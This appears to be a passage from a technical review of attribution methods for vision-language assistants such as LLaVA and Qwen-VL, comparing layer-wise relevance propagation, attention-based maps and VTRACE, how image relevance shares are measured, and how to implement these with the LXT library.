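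Achtibat and colleagues chose γ = 0.25 for the patch embedding and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. They kept the ε-rule for the linear layers inside attention.

### What γ does for AttnLRP on image classifiers

They tested the result on 3,200 ImageNet photographs in the same way as on LLaMa 2, but set pixels instead of tokens to zero. Higher scores are again better. ViT-B-16 is a base-size vision transformer with 16 × 16-pixel patches. The two ViT-L models are larger, and ViT-L-32 has 32 × 32-pixel patches.

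| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input×gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Relevancy propagation | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
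| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, changing CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule adds 3.53, and then switching to AttnLRP adds only 0.13. The treatment of attention hardly matters here, though it mattered a good deal in LLaMa 2. These encoders also lack the gated feed-forward blocks that helped AttnLRP in LLaMa 2.

KernelSHAP is a useful comparison because it doesn't use gradients. It hides random combinations of about 100 image regions, 2,000 times per photograph, and fits a simple model to the results. LRP with the γ-rule needs only a single backward pass and beats KernelSHAP on all three models.

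The ε-rule works better than its ViT-B-16 score suggests. On ViT-L-16, which has twice as many blocks, it scores 4.96, ahead of both relevancy propagation and KernelSHAP, so depth alone can't explain the noise. Cedro and Chlebus also found no simple effect of model size when they compared heat maps from 11 image classifiers with outlines of animals and diseased tissue. Smaller models' maps often matched the outlines as well as larger models' maps did, or better.

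The γ-rule's lead depends on tuning. Achtibat and colleagues tried several rules on each type of layer and kept the combination that did best in a perturbation test like the one in the table. The same settings did best on all three models, which were ImageNet classifiers, but they warn that other models may need different ones. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and the relevance that enters it has already passed through a whole decoder.

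The test may also favour pixel maps, since setting scattered pixels to zero can ruin a texture faster than removing a few patches. But fine detail alone isn't enough for a good score. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, scored −0.04 on ViT-B-16, no better than random.

### Relevance that never reaches a pixel

A vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch's vector to encode the patch's location. Suppose one entry of that vector is 1.0, of which the pixels supply 0.5, the position embedding 0.3 and a bias 0.2. If the entry has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule gives the pixels 1.0, the position embedding 0.6 and the bias 0.4, so half the relevance never reaches the pixel map. Biases in the encoder's linear and normalization layers absorb more relevance before it gets back to this vector.

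Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, measured the position embeddings' share in three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier. It was 17% of all relevance in the tiny model, 22% in the small one and 9% in the base one. They argue that heat maps should include it. For learned position embeddings they use the ε-rule:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

Here $E_i$ is the vector computed from the pixels, $P_i$ is the position embedding, and $z_i$ is their sum. The score for the position embedding then goes back to patch i. With a negligible ε, the two parts add up to $R(z_i)$, so stopping at the input to the first encoder block gives their total.

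Many decoders, including Vicuna, instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In every layer, Bakish and colleagues collect half the relevance of each rotated query and key as relevance for the rotation. Standard LRP treats a rotation as a fixed linear layer and loses no relevance there, so the new rule here moves relevance rather than recovering it.

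They compared their method with AttnLRP on DeiT, removing pixels in both orders and measuring the overlap with object outlines. The removal scores are for the predicted class:

| DeiT model and method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| Base, with position | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |
| Small, AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
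| Small, with position | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| Tiny, AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny, with position | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |

Position relevance helps most in identifying pixels the model can do without. Its effect on finding the most important pixels is mixed, and the new method loses three of six comparisons in that test when scores for the true class are included. In the paper's examples, position relevance covers whole animals, while AttnLRP's map highlights a few patches. This is consistent with the results, because a broader map keeps the object intact for longer when unimportant pixels are removed first.

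Part of the gain may come from how the method adds up its scores, keeping only positive values separately for every layer. When Bakish and colleagues dropped this step in a test on LLaMa 2, their method fell below AttnLRP on three of four measures. They did not report the same check for images.

Whether to include position relevance depends on what the map should show. Their argument includes a toy network whose output depends only on the positions of its tokens. AttnLRP gives both tokens a score of zero, which they call unfaithful. But zero is correct if the map should show which pixels led to the answer, because changing the pixels would not change the output. For "What colour is the bus?", position relevance is better left out of a pixel map or shown separately. For "Which side of the road is the bus on?", it may be the most interesting part.

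Biases can also leave gaps in the pixel map. LLaVA subtracts an average colour from every pixel before the encoder runs, so a patch of exactly that colour, a warm mid-grey, enters the network as zeros. The ε-rule and the γ-rule both give zero inputs a score of zero. If the bus were this colour and the model answered "Grey", the pixel map could leave the bus blank while a decoder map marked it correctly. Stopping the propagation at the input to the first encoder block avoids this problem too.

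### Pixel maps for complete assistants

A brief search found no published LRP map from an answer token to the pixels in a LLaVA-, Qwen- or PaliGemma-type assistant. Two studies from 2025 backpropagate gradients along that whole path, but neither uses LRP.

Zhang and colleagues took the gradient of the first answer token's log-probability with respect to the image's pixels. The gradient was sometimes large in areas of a single colour, such as blue sky. This can happen because it measures how the log-probability would change if a new pattern appeared in the sky, even if the sky contains nothing useful. They therefore kept only areas near edges and averaged the gradient's size over each patch, which gave a map with the same 24 × 24 cells as a decoder map.

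They used the maps to choose a part of the image to enlarge and show to the model alongside the original. A better map should raise accuracy on TextVQA more:

| How the crop was chosen | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8% | 33.5% |
| Separate CLIP model | 48.6% | 39.6% |
| Pixel gradient | 51.7% | 42.2% |
| Attention relative to a generic request | 55.2% | 45.4% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1% | 45.7% |

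The pixel gradient contains some information about the question, since crops chosen with it were better than those chosen with a separate CLIP model. But gradient-weighted attention from a single decoder layer was clearly better on both models, even though it leaves out the encoder. Zhang and colleagues had selected that layer on a small set of TextVQA questions, which gave the method some advantage. The test also measures only whether a map locates a helpful region, which may not be the one the model originally used.

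Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, optimized a mask over the pixels instead. In their mask M, a value of 1 keeps a pixel of the image I and a value of 0 replaces it with a pixel of a blurred copy $\tilde I$:

$$\Phi(M)=I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)$$

The method then looks for the mask that minimizes

$$f(\Phi(M))-f(\Phi(1-M))+g(M)$$

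Here $f$ is the log-likelihood of the answer tokens that depend on the image. A good mask blurs a region that the answer needs, and the reverse mask shows that region alone and restores the answer. The penalty $g$ favours small, smooth regions. Each step needs the gradient of $f$ with respect to the mask, which for the first term is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial \Phi}\odot(I-\tilde I)$$

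This is input×gradient measured from the blurred image. A single map of this kind would probably be speckled, but here the gradients only guide a search, and the penalty smooths the result. The method takes about 7 seconds per question.

The table shows deletion and insertion AUC on questions from MMVP, a set of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. Lower deletion and higher insertion scores are better. LLaVA-OneVision processes an image at several resolutions, and Cambrian has four vision encoders.

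| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Cambrian-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.416 / 0.513 |
| Relevancy propagation | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.528 / 0.589 | Not applicable |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.576 / 0.551 | Not applicable |
| Optimized mask | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.375 / 0.657 |

The optimized mask scores best throughout, as expected, because its objective is almost the same as the test. Iterated integrated attributions, which apply the idea of integrated gradients repeatedly inside the network, nearly match it on LLaVA-1.5 but not on LLaVA-OneVision. The description of the baselines doesn't specify whether Grad-CAM and relevancy propagation stopped in the decoder, so we can't tell from their low scores what passing through the encoder would add.

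### When the extra step is worthwhile

Tracing relevance through the encoder is most useful when positions in the token grid correspond poorly to positions in the image. With several tiles or several encoders, pixels are the only coordinates that all the tokens share. Xing and colleagues had to rewrite LLaVA-OneVision's cropping step because the original code blocked the gradient to the pixels. A pixel map could also help when a decoder map highlights empty background, or when the evidence is smaller than one grid cell, such as a route number on a distant bus.

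For a large object in a single-resolution image, the decoder map is usually detailed enough, and carrying relevance through the encoder mainly adds noise. On ViT-B-16, LRP with the ε-rule scored 2.53 with pixel-level detail, while relevancy propagation scored 2.60 with only one value per patch. The finer map was no better until γ was tuned.

A sensible compromise for LLaVA is to run LRP back to the input of the first encoder block, add up the scores for each patch and compare the result with the decoder map on the same 24 × 24 grid. If the maps disagree about a patch of sky, covering that patch in the photograph tests whether the answer depended on its pixels, while replacing only its visual token tests whether the encoder had stored other information there.

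## How much of an answer do these methods credit to the image?

A map can rank the patches correctly without showing whether the photograph mattered much to the answer. LRP scores visual and text tokens on the same scale, so we can add up each group and compare the totals. If $\Phi_I$ is the summed relevance of the visual tokens and $\Phi_T$ that of the text tokens, the image share is

$$S=\frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_I+\Phi_T}$$

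If the photograph of the bus receives a relevance of 6 and the question receives 4, the image share for "Red" is 0.6. A share near zero might mean that the model guessed from the question, but it can have other causes.

### When the share is misleading

The share is easy to interpret when all the scores are positive. Negative scores can cancel positive ones:

| | Image scores | Text scores | Share from signed sums | Share from absolute values |
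|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence supports the answer | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image evidence conflicts | 5 and −4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Text opposes the answer | 3 | −2 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the image strongly raises and lowers the logit, but its signed share is the same as in the first row. In the third row, the share exceeds 1 because the text lowers the total.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* instead sums the absolute values of integrated-gradients scores. This stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but noise no longer averages out. If the scores of 576 visual tokens alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, their signed sum is 0 and their absolute sum is 5.76. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately is safer.

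Biases and AttnLRP's softmax rule absorb some relevance before it reaches any token. Suppose the logit is 18, the image receives 4, the text receives 6, and the other 8 is absorbed. The image then has 40% of the relevance assigned to tokens but only 22% of the logit. The absorbed relevance might not have been divided between image and text in the same ratio, since evidence that passes through more attention steps can lose more relevance.

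The choice of logit can matter even more, because the image's share of a single logit can be low even when the image determined the answer. Suppose the question adds 15 to the logits for both "red" and "blue", and the image adds 3 to "red" only. The image share for "red" is 3/18, or 0.17, but the image accounts for the entire difference between the two logits.

Rescaling the scores can also change the image's share of the total. Dividing every score by the same maximum leaves the share unchanged, but dividing the image and text maps by their separate maximums makes it meaningless. Shifting the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 is just as harmful. If the scores run from −1 to 4 and we rescale them to run from 0 to 1, a token with no relevance gets 0.2, and 576 such visual tokens add up to about 115.

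### Image shares in LLaVA and Qwen

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to measure the image share in three vision-language assistants' answers to 100 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. They also measured how much of the image relevance fell inside the box around the object.

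They then repeated the measurements with LIME, their method for making a model rely more on the image. (An older explanation method has the same name but is unrelated.) The accuracies in the table come from the larger POPE test on photographs from the MSCOCO dataset. Each cell shows the result without LIME, then with it:

| Model | Image share | Image relevance inside the box | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
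| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.36 | 79.83% → 87.89% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.41 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 83.70% → 87.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 85.34% → 86.40% |

Allouche and Keshet interpret the low shares as evidence that the models underuse the image. But with an image share of only 0.10, LLaVA answered about 80% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The prompt also ended with "Please answer yes or no", which probably raised the logits for both answers and so added to the text's share. Explaining the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would remove that effect.

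The share may also depend on the language model. AttnLRP assigned 10% of the relevance to the sound in SALMONN, an audio assistant that, like LLaVA, uses Vicuna, and 34% in Qwen2-Audio, another audio assistant. Such differences could come from the prompt template or from how AttnLRP behaves in each decoder, so comparing shares between models is risky.

Allouche and Keshet scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 but do not say how. They seem unlikely to have simply shifted the lowest score to 0 for LLaVA, because nearly all of the 576 visual tokens would then need scores near 0. Even if 60 text tokens all had the maximum score of 1, a visual share of 0.10 would leave the visual tokens an average of only 0.012.

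The box figures, like scores in the energy pointing game, are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the boxes covered.

### Optimizing the model for relevance

While the model chooses each word, LIME adds small changes to the keys and values in every decoder layer. It adjusts these changes in seven gradient steps and discards them before the next word. The first part of its objective is

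$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in I}\log\frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Phi_k/\tau}}$$

Here $I$ is the set of $N$ visual tokens, $k$ runs over all visual and text tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in relevance count. Lowering this loss moves relevance from text to image. A second term penalizes changes to the model's original next-word probabilities.

Since LIME optimizes for image relevance, the rise from 0.10 to 0.17 mainly shows that the optimization worked. The gain in accuracy is more informative, and it did not come just from the model answering "Yes" more often. If half the questions concerned objects that were present, the scores on the split with randomly chosen absent objects imply that LLaVA with LIME found about 85% of the present objects, up from 77%, and wrongly reported about 5% of the absent ones, down from 10%.

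However, a larger rise in image share did not always bring a larger gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL's share rose by 0.09, more than LLaVA's, but its accuracy improved by only about one percentage point. MemVR, a method that changes hidden representations without optimizing relevance, reached 86.93% on LLaVA, so most of LLaVA's gain was possible without LRP.

The box measure is a slightly better test, because LIME does not optimize it directly. The relevance loss is lowest when relevance is spread evenly over the image, yet the share of relevance inside the box rose in all three models. Allouche and Keshet explain that changes to keys and values can shift relevance only in ways the model is already sensitive to. Their derivation, a linear approximation around the unmodified model, shows why the increase need not be even, but the finding that it falls on the object in question is empirical.

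### Did the corrected answers gain more image relevance?

In an appendix, Allouche and Keshet divide the 100 LLaVA answers by whether they were correct before and after LIME:

| Without LIME → with LIME | Answers | Mean change in image share | Mean change in relevance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → correct | 23 | +0.121 | +0.147 |
| Correct → correct | 64 | +0.058 | +0.071 |
| Wrong → wrong | 11 | +0.031 | +0.026 |
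| Correct → wrong | 2 | +0.019 | −0.008 |

Image share rose most for the corrected answers, which fits the idea that relying more on the image fixed them. But the table gives only changes, so it does not show whether wrong answers had a lower image share to begin with.

The paper calls the wrong answers hallucinations. But the box measure requires the object to be in the photograph, so the correct answer should always have been "Yes", and a wrong answer meant that the model missed a real object. Another possible reason for the larger gains is that the explained word changed from "No" to "Yes" in the corrected group, and "Yes" may receive more image relevance because there are patches that support it.

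Captioning is a more direct test of whether a model invents objects. With LIME, the percentage of LLaVA's captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also covered slightly fewer of the real objects.

Another experiment varied which tokens' relevance the optimization raised or lowered. Allouche and Keshet describe the test set as POPE questions about objects that were present:

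| Tokens targeted | Direction | LLaVA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.24% |
| Random tokens | Raised | 83.35% |
| All visual tokens (LIME) | Raised | 90.44% |
| All visual tokens | Lowered | 82.65% |
| Visual tokens inside the box | Raised | 92.12% |
| Visual tokens inside the box | Lowered | 79.82% |

This is the paper's best evidence that AttnLRP's scores relate to something the model uses. Changing the relevance of the box tokens affected accuracy in the expected direction, and lowering it for those tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it across the whole image.

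The random control is less informative about location because its random set was as large as the set of visual tokens. With 576 visual tokens and 60 text tokens, it would contain about 90% of each. The control therefore shows that raising image and text tokens together does not help, but it does not test a random region of the photograph.

The reported scores also don't fit the description of the test set. F1 combines the percentage of "Yes" answers that are correct with the percentage of present objects that the model finds. If every object is present, every "Yes" is correct, so an accuracy of 83.24% implies an F1 of 90.9. The paper reports an F1 of 83.12, so the test may have included absent objects.

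We could test whether LIME makes a model rely more on the image by blurring it and comparing how much the logit falls with and without LIME. Allouche and Keshet do not report such a test, so the higher relevance share is only indirect evidence.

### Evidence carried by earlier words

POPE answers are only one word long, which avoids the problem that a model can predict later words in an answer from earlier ones. If we ask, "Is the bus the same colour as a fire engine?" and the model writes, "The bus is red, so yes," it can use "red" to predict "yes".

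When "red" re-enters the decoder, the software looks up that word's fixed vector, which is the same whether the model chose "red" because of the photograph or because of the question. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so a backward pass from "yes" stops at this vector and counts its relevance as text, even if the model wrote "red" because of the image.

A backward pass can trace some of the image information that passes through text. The position that holds "red" can also receive information from the visual tokens through attention, and the backward pass can follow that route. The same is true of words in the prompt. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) first identifies the text tokens that receive image information inside the model, then removes image tokens to find its source. In LLaVA models, most of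 the important image tokens lay on the main object. However, the backward pass does not capture why the model chose an earlier word.

To recover that part, we need a separate attribution for each generated word. Suppose the shares are:

| Word explained | Image | Question | Earlier word "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| "yes", direct | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "yes", traced through "red" | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

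The image contributes 0.3 directly and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through "red", so its traced share is 0.6. A single backward pass would report only half of that. For a longer answer, let $d_t$ be the direct image share of word t and $g_{tu}$ the share that it owes to an earlier generated word u. The traced image share is then

$$s_t=d_t+\sum_{u<t}g_{tu}\,s_u$$

We compute the image's share of the credit for the first generated word, then for each later word in order. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies a similar idea to text models. Its method, CAGE, gives each generated token a row of scores in a table, then passes influence back through the earlier generated tokens to the prompt. The scores can come from different attribution methods, so AttnLRP could supply them.

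GLIMPSE also passes relevance between generated tokens, but Shen deliberately leaves this step out of the overall heat map. DEX-AR's token filter only selects which words' maps to include.

The multiplication is a convention rather than a measurement. The 0.6 is the photograph's share of the logit for "red", but the photograph may have contributed a larger share of the difference between the logits for "red" and "blue". If it supplied all of that difference, using a share of 1 for "red" would raise the traced total to 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

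To test the whole route, we should cover the bus and let the model write the complete answer again. If we keep "red" in the sequence and measure only the probability of "yes", the test misses the image's influence through "red", just as the backward pass does. LIME has a related problem with captions because it treats previously written words as text and shifts relevance away from them, even if they came from the image.

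### How "Tracing the Evidence" follows longer reasoning

*Tracing the Evidence*, published in September 2026, introduces VTRACE for models that reason in writing before they answer. In one example, an officer's cap in the photograph influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when the method followed only the highest-scoring path, and 2nd when it included all paths.

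VTRACE does not use LRP. For every pair of tokens, it scores how much the earlier token i contributed to what attention added at the later position j:

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_l\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;\sum_h A^{lh}_{ji}\,\tilde f^{\,lh}_i\cdot\Delta^l_j\big)}{\lVert\Delta^l_j\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta^l_j$ is the vector that attention adds at position j in layer l, and $A^{lh}_{ji}$ is the weight that head h gives token i when computing that vector. The vector $\tilde f^{\,lh}_i$ is what the head would copy from i, minus the average for all input tokens of the same kind, image or text, so an image token gets credit for what distinguishes it from other image tokens.

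VTRACE divides the matrix by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, then adds up the paths of every length:

$$R=\hat W+\hat W^2+\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

The sum is finite because each token contributes only to later tokens. Each token's score is its total contribution to the selected output tokens, multiplied by 1 plus the credit it received from earlier tokens.

The contributions to a position need not sum to 1, so these values are not shares like those in the worked example, and long paths can gain too much weight, as in relevancy propagation. The formula also does not account for the one-position offset, so the credit at the position of "red" belongs to the prediction of the word after "red".

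Including longer paths raised the image's share of the answer's total from 0.7% with direct contributions only to 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Some increase is expected whichever inputs the model used, because long paths tend to end near the start of the sequence, as in relevancy propagation.

VTRACE therefore sets the final image share by a separate test. It replaces the image tokens, the question tokens or both with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. If these drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's contribution is its Shapley value:

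$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\,(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T)$$

For example, if the drops are 6, 4 and 8, the image contributes 5 and the text 3, so the image's share is 0.625. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by the same factor to match that share. Someone could rescale an LRP map the same way or use the test to check LIME's figure of 0.10. The result would still depend on how the model handles padding.

### What the tests of VTRACE found

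The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B and six visual reasoning benchmarks, including MMStar and MathVista. The researchers recorded one response per question and kept it fixed. They then blurred image patches in order of score, in some tests also replacing question tokens, and measured the likelihood of the response. The table shows the AUCs for VTRACE and four of the seven older methods, averaged over the six benchmarks. Lower deletion AUCs and higher insertion AUCs are better.

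| Method | Image only, deletion / insertion | Image and text, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 0.389 / 0.577 | 0.249 / 0.536 |
| Rollout | 0.414 / 0.584 | 0.290 / 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.376 / 0.585 | 0.240 / 0.549 |
| FlashTrace | 0.382 / 0.585 | 0.224 / 0.573 |
| VTRACE | 0.338 / 0.636 | 0.182 / 0.614 |

IFR traces direct contributions to the answer, and FlashTrace follows them through a limited number of reasoning steps. The other three baselines were ReAGent, HETA and FlowTracer. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM or relevancy propagation.

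VTRACE scored best on every benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B. It also led in all but a few tests on Qwen3-VL-4B and two sizes of InternVL3.5. One exception was VisualPuzzles on InternVL3.5-8B, where rollout had a slightly better image insertion score, 0.622 to 0.617.

Most of the improvement comes from following indirect paths. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered the insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the adjusted image share lowered it only to 0.602. The tests therefore support VTRACE's ranking of tokens much more than its estimate of how much the image mattered overall.

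They also do not directly test whether VTRACE follows the effect of earlier words correctly, because the response stays fixed and its likelihood includes every word of the reasoning. In the bus example, covering the bus would lower the probability of "red", and so the likelihood of the whole response, even if "red" had no effect on "yes". Letting the model write a new response after each change would be a more direct test, but it would be harder to score because the wording could change.

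VTRACE also depends on what the model writes. According to *Tracing the Evidence*, it can miss important regions that the written reasoning does not clearly reflect. In a photograph of a snooker player, it marked the relevant balls but also the player and the edge of the table, and did slightly worse than AttnLRP at finding the patches that mattered most when blurred.

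## What does each method need to run, and how do errors show?

A vision-language model normally writes its answer without keeping the information a backward pass needs, so to explain the answer we run the model again on the finished text. The method determines how much memory this takes and how much of the model's code we have to change.

### The working procedure

1. Let the assistant answer as usual, and append the answer's tokens to the prompt.
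2. Turn off gradients for the model's weights, which saves memory.
3. Convert the text to vectors, insert the visual tokens in their places, and turn on gradient tracking for the sequence.
4. Send the whole sequence through the decoder in one pass.
5. Select the logit of the chosen token at the position before it, which is position 600 for "Red".
6. Run one backward pass from that logit and compute the scores.
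7. Clear the gradients before explaining the next token.

The second run reproduces the first because the causal mask stops each position from attending to later tokens. Apart from rounding, the vector at position 600 is the same whether or not "Red" follows it.

The *Quickstart* for LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, follows nearly the same steps for a text model. It traces the highest logit back to the input, but an assistant that samples its tokens at random may have written a less likely one. In that case, we need to start from the logit of the token it wrote.

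Step 7 is needed because PyTorch, the framework behind LXT, adds new gradients to old ones. Without step 7, the second token's map would also contain the first token's map. To get a combined map, we can start one backward pass from several logits, as Achtibat and colleagues did for multi-token answers. For LRP and input×gradient, this gives exactly the sum of the separate maps, but for relevancy propagation it doesn't, because that method removes negative products and multiplies gradients from different layers.

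### Where a backward pass gets cut off

During generation, the decoder keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in a cache, so each step processes only one new position. Generation code usually runs without gradient tracking, which leaves no record of how the model computed the cached keys and values. If we turn tracking on only for the step that predicts a later word, the backward pass stops at the cache.

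LRP and Grad-CAM on visual tokens then get no gradient for the image. Relevancy propagation still gets the current position's attention to the visual tokens, so it produces a map, but one that omits every route through earlier text. In the example where the bus added 0.5 to a logit directly and 2.0 through the word "colour", the map would omit the larger contribution.

This mistake may not show on the first answer token, because the model processes the whole prompt in one step to predict it, and tracing that step records every path. A program that works on one-word answers may therefore fail on longer ones, from the second token onward. LXT's tutorial avoids the problem by turning the cache off.

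Pixel maps also need gradient tracking in the vision encoder. Some code runs the encoder without recording its operations, because its weights were frozen during training. The decoder then treats the visual tokens as constants, and no gradient reaches the image. Turning off gradients only for the encoder's weights doesn't cause this problem, because PyTorch still records how the output depends on the image.

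### Memory and time

| Method | What it needs from the decoder | Changes to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on visual tokens | One layer's vectors and their gradients | None |
| Grad-CAM on an attention map | One layer's map and its gradient | None |
| Relevancy propagation | Every layer's map and its gradient | None |
| DEX-AR | Gradients of every layer's map, at the predicting position | A separate logit for each layer |
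| LRP | The input vectors and their modified gradients | New rules for several operations |

Methods that use attention maps often can't run with a model's default settings. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute attention in small blocks and never store the full map. We have to switch to a slower implementation that does, and the maps can be large. For 2,000 tokens, 28 layers and 28 heads, at 2 bytes per number, they take

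$$2000^2\times28\times28\times2\text{ bytes}\approx6.3\text{ GB}$$

and their gradients take as much again. LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 600 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads, needs only about 0.7 GB for its maps. With 3,000 tokens, roughly what LLaVA-NeXT uses, the same decoder would need 18 GB.

Relevancy propagation can avoid most of this. We need only the predicting position's row of the relevancy matrix, which we can compute from the last layer to the first:

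$$r\leftarrow r+r\bar A_l,\qquad l=L,\dots,1$$

Here $r$ starts with 1 at the predicting position and 0 everywhere else. In the earlier example with two image tokens, this gives the same scores, 0.42 and 0.50. The backward pass also goes through the layers in this order, so a program can recompute one layer's map, use it and discard it. In the 2,000-token example, one map takes 0.22 GB.

Running time depends mainly on the number of backward passes. Grad-CAM, relevancy propagation and LRP need one per answer token. DEX-AR, by Bousselham and colleagues, computes a separate gradient at every layer, but each covers only a short part of the network. Integrated gradients repeats the full backward pass, 20 times in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Relevancy propagation adds little computation beyond its backward pass. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, its matrix products take about 14 billion operations for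 600 tokens, compared with about 8 trillion for one forward pass through the decoder. If it runs much more slowly than Grad-CAM, the implementation is the first thing to check.

Any backward pass also needs values from the forward pass. Gradient checkpointing saves only some of them and recomputes the rest, at the cost of a second forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues compare LRP with removing one token at a time, where $N_L$ is the number of layers and $N_T$ the number of tokens:

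| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with checkpointing | $O(1)$ | $O(\sqrt{N_L})$ |
| Removing one token at a time | $O(N_T)$ | $O(1)$ |

Both columns are relative to a single forward pass. LRP always takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while testing 576 visual tokens by removal takes 576 forward passes. The square root comes from saving values at regular intervals. With 36 layers, for example, a program can save every sixth layer and recompute six layers at a time. (The paper's text calls the memory growth logarithmic, which doesn't match its own table.)

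Removal has the advantage when memory is short. Achtibat and colleagues could run it on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 with 4,096 tokens, but LRP with checkpointing needed more than the 160 GB on their four GPUs. The model's weights alone take about 140 GB at 2 bytes each. They also ran the benchmark without FlashAttention because their LRP implementation needed the attention weights.

### Writing LRP as a modified gradient

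A newer formulation no longer needs those weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that AttnLRP is input×gradient with a few changes to the gradient. We write each relevance as a value times a modified gradient $g$, so that $R_j=y_jg_j$. With a negligible ε, the ε-rule for a linear layer becomes

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{y_j}\,y_jg_j=x_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j$$

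The outputs $y_j$ cancel, leaving the input times its ordinary gradient. Linear layers therefore need no special rule. The same substitution works for the other operations:

| Operation | Change to the gradient for AttnLRP |
|---|---|
| Linear layers, residual additions, softmax | None |
| Activation functions | Replace the slope with output divided by input |
| Query times key, attention weight times value, gate times value | Halve the gradient |
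| Normalization | Treat the divisor as a constant |

For example, at an input of 1, the activation function SiLU outputs 0.731 and has a slope of 0.928. AttnLRP multiplies the gradient by 0.731 instead of 0.928, so the input gets the same relevance as the output.

None of these changes requires a stored attention map. LXT halves the gradients of the queries and keys just before a fused kernel and the gradient of the output just after it. The kernel uses the softmax's ordinary gradient, as AttnLRP's rule requires. For CP-LRP, we would instead block the gradient at the queries and keys and leave the output's gradient unchanged.

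### What LXT supports

LXT 2.1 supports LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Its description page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, also lists Qwen 3 as experimental, with the warning "Attribution skewed toward first token". *Tracing the Evidence* used AttnLRP as a baseline on Qwen3-VL, whose decoder belongs to the Qwen 3 family. If that implementation had the same problem, the baseline's scores may be too low.

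Neither LLaVA nor Qwen2.5-VL is on the list, and the main tutorial has no example that traces a written answer back to an image. LLaVA-1.5 should be fairly easy to add because its language model, Vicuna, has the LLaMA architecture. Qwen2.5-VL has its own decoder code, so LXT's changes for Qwen 2 may not apply to it. If LXT misses a layer, that layer still runs and returns ordinary gradients, with no error message.

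LXT doesn't provide the γ-rule for the encoder. Its tutorial uses the rule from another library, Zennit, tries 15 combinations of γ values and suggests judging the heat maps by eye. A deletion test would be a better guide, since a clean-looking map can be wrong.

The tutorial also warns that heat maps for GPT-2 can have the wrong sign, because most of its logits are negative. It suggests starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at every other token in a vocabulary of N, which compares the chosen token's logit with the average logit. The tutorial calls this equivalent to explaining the token's probability, but a probability depends mostly on likely competitors, such as "blue" when the chosen token is "Red", whereas the average counts every token equally.

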